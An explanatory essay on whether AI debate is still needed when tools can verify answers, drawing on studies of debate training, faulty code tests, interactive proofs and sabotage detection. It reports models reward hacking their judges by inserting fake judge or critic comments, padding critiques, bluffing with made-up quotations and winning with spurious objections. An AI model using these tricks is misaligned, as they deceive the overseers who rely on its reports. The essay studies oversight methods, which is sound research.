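In an ordinary debate, the opponent can counter a misleading but true statement by supplying the missing context, such as the tests that failed or the security flaw the statement doesn't address. This works when the omission affects who wins. In the bridge debate, the hint about maintenance doesn't affect who wins, so the opponent has no reason to spend a turn correcting it. Allowing the opponent to challenge a run of steps gives it a reason, because a debater caught shifting its answers loses.

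### When does an opponent help?

An opponent can expose a bad check only if it can see the check. If the transcript shows only a debater's claim that "the account balance is $4,182.30", the opponent can do little, but if it also shows that the tool returned a blacked-out value, the debater obviously made up the number. Full records may contain private information, however, and *Actions with Receipts* recommends controlling access to them and limiting how long they are kept. If those limits also apply to the opponent, it may not see the output it needs.

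The opponent also needs an incentive to object to a misleading tool result. A debater normally gains by discrediting the other side's evidence, but not if its own case depends on the same flaw. Suppose two debaters submit different programs that are both wrong but pass the same faulty test. Exposing the test would discredit both programs, so neither debater has an incentive to do it. The rules could reward a debater for proving that the test is faulty, even if this discredits its own program.

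The judge also has to be able to check an opponent's objection. An opponent who says a test is rigged can support the claim with a wrong program that passes the test, which the judge can run. Without such evidence, the judge has only the opponent's word. Planted pages and misleading emphasis are harder to expose with a check like this, so an opponent is likely to be less useful against them than against invented output.

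Even a motivated opponent can miss the same errors as the debater, especially if both are copies of one model. Suppose an opponent misses one bad check in ten. Adding a second opponent with the same miss rate would reduce this to one in a hundred if their mistakes were independent, but would leave it at one in ten if they made exactly the same mistakes. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude had written them. This bias could be a source of shared error in debates, but Anthropic measured it only in grading.

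People can also miss the same errors as each other. In Gurram's study, three people marked 100 answers by comparing them with descriptions of the tasks, and all three agreed on 91. Software that checked the logs gave a different verdict from the majority on 18 answers. Gurram replayed the tools to settle these cases, and the results supported the software in 16, the people in none, and were ambiguous in two. In eight of the 18, the model had described a plausible result without running any tool. An opponent with only the same descriptions would probably have made the same mistakes, but one who could read the logs could have pointed out that no tool had run.

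## If tools can verify so much, is debate still needed?

A judge who can count a poem's words with a few lines of code doesn't need two AI systems to argue about its length. As tools improve, the same may become true of much harder questions. There are four main views of what that leaves for debate to do:

- Where a tool can settle the answer, debate is redundant.
- Debate is still needed to find the right thing to check and to connect the result to the question.
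- Demanding full evidence and having an opponent partly duplicate each other, but the judge should have both because people make mistakes when they check. Bowman took this view in 2023.
- Every debate had to end in something the judge could verify anyway, so tools only enlarge the set of disputes that debate can settle.

All four can be right, because they fit different tasks.

### Training with a judge and training with an answer key

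The clearest support for the idea that tools make debate redundant comes from a paper in favour of debate. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in August 2026, compared three ways of training one model to solve mathematics problems. The model was of the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the problems resembled those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult contest for high-school students. The methods differed in where the reward came from:

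| Method | Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|---|
| RLAIF | A weaker model judges the solution | 72.6% |
| Debate | The same judge also reads a critique | 74.7% |
| RLVR | Software compares the final answer with an answer key | 77.3% |

In the debates, the model in training played both the solver and the critic. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about 67% of the problems and did not change during training. It voted eight times on each solution. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. Neither model had tools, and the solver's prompt prohibited writing code.

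The answer key came out ahead. Debate made up a little under half of the distance between the judge alone and the answer key:

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45

That fraction is rough because it depends on a single RLVR run. If that run had peaked one point higher, debate would have closed only 37% of the gap.

The more important difference appeared after accuracy peaked. With the judge alone, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. The solver had learned to insert fake comments from the judge or the critic into its solutions, and about 90% of its solutions contained them by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With debate, accuracy stayed close to its peak for much longer. Developers without an answer key can't see when accuracy peaks, so they need a method that doesn't get worse if they train for too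 long.

Debate also led to reward hacking by the critic. In early experiments without a word limit, its critiques grew longer until it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long texts, whereas length would make no difference to a check against an answer key. Limits of 50 to 150 words stopped the growth but left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably produce critics that exploit the judge unless developers restrict them in a similar way. They also describe a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

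Instructions had little effect compared with rewards. One version of the critic's prompt told it to confirm correct solutions. The critic often did so early in training but rarely did later, because conceding earned it no reward. When the solver's prompt told it to give wrong answers, the solver went back to solving the problems correctly, apparently because that was an easier way to win.

RLVR had the highest accuracy on new problems, but its reward was well above that level on the training problems, a much larger gap than with either judge-based method. The gap grew when the model trained on only a fifth of the problems. Kenton and colleagues write that they don't understand why, but they guess in an appendix that a trick that fools the judge may work on any problem, while a mathematical skill helps with only some. If that is right, the smaller gap is no advantage for the judge-based methods,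 because part of what carries over to new problems is the ability to fool the judge.

Kenton and colleagues want debate for tasks that have no answer key, such as summarising long documents, reviewing the records of coding agents, doing open-ended research and weighing values. In their debate training, they used an answer key only to measure how often the judge was wrong, and they write that anyone who had the correct answers would "simply use them directly". Their experiment doesn't show that debate works on tasks without a key. They warn that without a definite answer, a judge may find it much harder to tell a sound argument from one that only sounds plausible.

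### A puzzle that a program could solve or get wrong

One problem in the DeepMind paper shows why a tool can sometimes, but not always, replace a debate. During the day, a boss delivers letters 1 to 9 in order, putting each on top of a pile. Whenever there is time, the secretary types the top letter. At lunch, a colleague learns only that letter 8 has been typed. In how many orders could the secretary type the remaining letters after lunch?

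A solver trained with the judge alone answered 128. It reasoned that each of letters 1 to 7 is either still in the pile or already typed, which gives 2^7 = 128 possibilities. It also assumed the secretary would always type letter 9 first after lunch, and it wrote that Bob, the critic, "can't find flaws", although no critic had taken part. The judge accepted the answer.

But letter 9 might already have been typed before lunch, or it might arrive later in the afternoon. If k of the first seven letters remain, the secretary must type them from the highest number to the lowest. Letter 9 can come before, between or after them, which gives k + 1 orders, and there is one more order if it is already done. Adding up the possibilities gives:

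Σ C(7, k) × (k + 2) = 448 + 256 = 704, for k from 0 to 7

Here C(7, k) is the number of ways to choose which k letters remain. A judge with an interpreter could get the same answer by simulating every possible working day, and wouldn't need a debate.

However, if the judge only ran the solver's own calculation, it would get 128 and approve the mistake. A program the solver wrote would probably contain the same assumption about letter 9. A critic can help by pointing out that letter 9 might already have been typed, so the judge knows the program has to allow for that. Many current models would write the right program without this hint. Debate is useful for finding checks only when the judge would otherwise overlook something.

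Another experiment by Kenton and colleagues suggests that tools could help critics too. When they trained the critic with the answer key and kept the solver fixed, the critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well. When they rewarded the critic for getting the judge to reach the right verdict, the critic improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge was too hard to persuade or that its verdicts were too noisy to learn from. If the judge could run a check that the critic proposed, the critic would need less skill at persuasion, but this is a guess because the debates had no tools.

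### Faulty tests and incomplete answer keys

A tool can replace debate only if its result is correct, and many automatic tests are wrong. Elasky and colleagues used debates to look for problems in BigCodeBench's programming tasks, and flagged problems in 57% of them. For each task, models wrote programs and debated them. A language model then read the transcript along with the task description, the tests and a reference solution. When both debaters argued well and still disagreed, the researchers took this as a strong sign that something was wrong with the task.

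The review found 1,231 problems, 927 of which could change whether a program counted as correct. There were 552 ambiguous descriptions, 358 faulty tests and 243 tests that a trivial program could pass.

In one task, a program had to clean up file names, and three of the names reduced to "txt". The test required three files called "txt" in the same folder, which no real file system allows. Both debaters wrote programs that gave the files different names, and the judge approved both programs, but both failed the test. In another task, the description specified a constant called DATA, but the test file never defined it, so every program that followed the description crashed. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) based on these tests would give no reward to a model that did exactly what the task required.

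Elasky and colleagues didn't repeat the review without the transcripts, so it isn't clear how many of the problems the debates helped to reveal. After a later pass over tasks found fair in the first review, they improved another 122, mostly because the tests were too weak. They accepted a new test only if the reference solution passed it.

Elasky and colleagues argue that faulty tests hurt debate more than consultancy, because only debate rewards someone for pointing out that a correct program fails a faulty test.

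Mathematical answer keys are usually more reliable, but they check only the final answer. In a trial debate, a solver found the right maximum for an inequality but assumed the most important step, and the critic accepted that step without proving it. Grading by an answer key would have given the solution full credit, whereas a better critic could have caught the gap. In a second trial, the solver and critic agreed that the answer to a problem about sharing candy was 300. The official answer was different, so checking against the key exposed an error that the critic had missed. Elasky and colleagues left this kind of mathematics out of their main experiments because a correct final answer was such weak evidence that the argument for it was sound.

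### Why Bowman wanted an opponent as well as evidence

Bowman protects against a false verdict in two ways. The judge must wait for a complete case, and an opponent is present. A perfect judge would need only the complete case. One AI system could present it, and the judge would accept it if everything checked out.

Bowman called the two protections "somewhat redundant" but wanted to keep both, because he didn't want to rely on human reasoning being infallible. The experiment with human debaters supports his caution, since even after months of practice its judges were confidently wrong on 6% or 7% of the questions. Having an opponent also saved work. Debates were 68% as long as consultancies, because a judge facing a single consultant had to think of every important question alone.

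When an audience member suggested a system more like peer review, in which people argue for what they believe, Bowman compared debate to a criminal trial. He said reviewers usually have honest motives, but nobody should assume that about a language model, even one that picks its own side.

The case for debate is strongest when a person has to do part of the checking. An opponent adds little when software compares a number with an answer key, because the software won't miss a line as a tired person might. An opponent can still be useful if a person has to decide whether the answer key is right.

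### Methods that drop the opponent

Other researchers use a verifier without a debate. In prover-verifier games, developers train a strong model, the prover, to write solutions that a weaker model, the verifier, can check. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Kirchner and colleagues found in 2024 that this training also made solutions easier for people to check under time pressure. Elasky and colleagues point out that the training aims for reasoning that is easy to follow, which doesn't guarantee a true conclusion.

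A related method, Self-Proving Models, uses a fixed verifier that questions the model about each answer it gives. The verifier must reliably reject wrong answers from any model, including a dishonest one. Someone has to write the verifier by hand, which is possible for a task with exact rules, but nobody knows how to write one that decides whether a research plan is sensible.

A single critique takes less work than a debate, and it provided almost all of debate's benefit when Elasky and colleagues graded finished answers. They also cite earlier work in which model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and programs, though the models sometimes invented problems.

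Training may need more than that. In preliminary experiments by Kenton and colleagues, a critic that did not learn alongside the solver gave results similar to or worse than having no critic. They also made the judge very weak by turning off its reasoning and limiting its verdict to fewer than fifty words. The critic then learned to bluff, often by making up quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply raised its accuracy nearly to the level that debate had reached with the normal judge. A simple text match would also have exposed the false quotations, using much less compute than another round of debate.

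The September 2026 paper *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* goes further and leaves a person alone with one AI system. The person questions the system about a claim, one small check at a time, and rejects the claim as soon as a check fails. Let q be the highest chance that a false claim passes a check done correctly, and c the lowest chance that the person does a check correctly. A false claim then passes one check with a probability of at most:

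1 − c(1 − q)

Suppose q is 50% and c is 95%. The formula gives 52.5%, so a false claim has at most a 4% chance of passing five checks. A true claim has at least a 77% chance of passing all five, provided the AI system answers every question adequately. Each further check makes a false claim less likely to pass, but it also gives the person another chance to reject a true claim by mistake.

Random checking, like random testing of a program, is much less useful when each check has little chance of finding the error. The paper's main example is a conference schedule that an AI system says has no clashes. If the schedule breaks one of 1,000 requirements, a person would need about 3,000 random checks to have a 95% chance of finding the clash, so it would be quicker to check all 1,000 in order. An opponent who has noticed the clash could name the two sessions, and a short program could find it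 in less than a second without an opponent or any questions.

In the paper's own tests, language models played both prover and verifier on two sets of very hard questions, and no people took part. The answers that the verifier accepted without changes were more accurate than the rest for only some pairs of models. In two further tests, the verifier rejected most of the wrong answers that the prover was told to defend.

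### Looking for sabotage in AI research

Checking research done by AI systems is one of the tasks people most want debate for, because new research has no answer key. *[Research Note] Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators* (Yudelson, Oza and colleagues, 2026) tests debate on a version of the problem where the truth is known. The benchmark contains the code of real AI safety projects and subtly sabotaged copies. People are bad at telling the two apart.

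In tests of detecting sabotaged projects, debate gave little or no benefit over a single judge. A method in which many agents worked in parallel, each investigating one specific way the project might have been sabotaged, looked somewhat better and raised AUROC by about 0.09. AUROC is the chance that a method rates a randomly chosen sabotaged project as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. The improvement could be due to chance, and the work is still in progress.

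The result counts against the idea that debate is a good way to find what to check. Sabotaged research can contain a flaw anywhere in a large body of code, and two systems arguing about the whole project may never look in the right place. Narrow investigations cover many places, but they also raise false alarms, so a judge still has to decide which suspicions are justified. Debating one suspicious line of code, with the ability to run it, would be much easier than debating the whole project. Yudelson and colleagues compared debate with narrow investigations, and a natural next step would be to test the two in sequence.

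### Where a debate has to end

The theory of debate already includes tools. The debate over prime numbers ended when the judge tested one number, and doubly-efficient debate ends with one calculation or one question to an oracle. Bowman likewise wanted every answer to rest on something that a person fully understood. A judge with a code interpreter can end the argument earlier, because it can run a whole program instead of following the program's steps. If it can settle a question before the argument starts, that question doesn't need a debate.

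Tools can't settle every dispute, because some come down to human judgment. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, lists three things debate would need in order to reward AI systems for what people actually want: good human input, a guarantee that training explores enough possible behaviour, and a solution to the obfuscated arguments problem. The first depends on people's judgment about what they want, which a better code interpreter doesn't improve.

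Debate may be unable to settle some questions, even with tools. *Debate update*, a post about obfuscated arguments, warns that many important decisions can't be justified by an argument small or robust enough for debate to verify. An experienced doctor may be right that a patient is about to get worse without being able to give reasons that would convince anyone else. An AI system could have similar knowledge from its training data. The post concludes that people would then need other grounds for trusting what the system has learned. A tool could compare the system's past predictions with what happened, but that wouldn't supply an argument for the latest prediction.

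### Dividing the work between tools and debate

The choice depends on whether a tool can settle the whole question and on whether someone has to interpret its result:

| Task | What to use | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Contest mathematics with a reliable answer key | Tool | The key settles the answer, and no critic can talk it round |
| A schedule with exact rules | Tool | A program can check every rule |
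| Whether a long summary is fair | Debate, with checked quotations | A text match confirms the words, and people have to judge the emphasis |
| Which of two policies is better | Debate, with tools for the facts | The sides may agree on every fact and still disagree about values |
| Whether a program does what a vaguely worded request asks | Both | Tests show what the program does, and debaters can argue about what the user wanted |
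| Whether a formal theorem answers the original question | Both | Lean checks the proof, and a critic can look for a case that the statement gets wrong |
| Whether a research project contains sabotage | Many narrow searches, then possibly debate | Finding the flaw is the hard part, and debate about the whole project has not helped so far |

The rows that call for debate are supported mostly by argument rather than experiments, because researchers have tested debate mainly on tasks with known answers, where they could measure how well it worked. The boundary between what tools can settle and what needs debate will also move. In the programming debates, stronger judges gained less from a critic, and a judge that writes good tests will probably need one even less often.

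Developers can also use debate to check the tools themselves. Suppose a company trains a model on 100,000 programs and uses automatic tests to determine the rewards. At the earlier estimate of about 6 cents per coding debate, debating every program would cost about $6,000, while debating a random 1,000 would cost about $60. If 5% of the programs come from tasks with faulty tests, the sample will contain about 50 such programs. Developers can then repair each faulty test that a debate exposes, which corrects the reward for every program written for that task.
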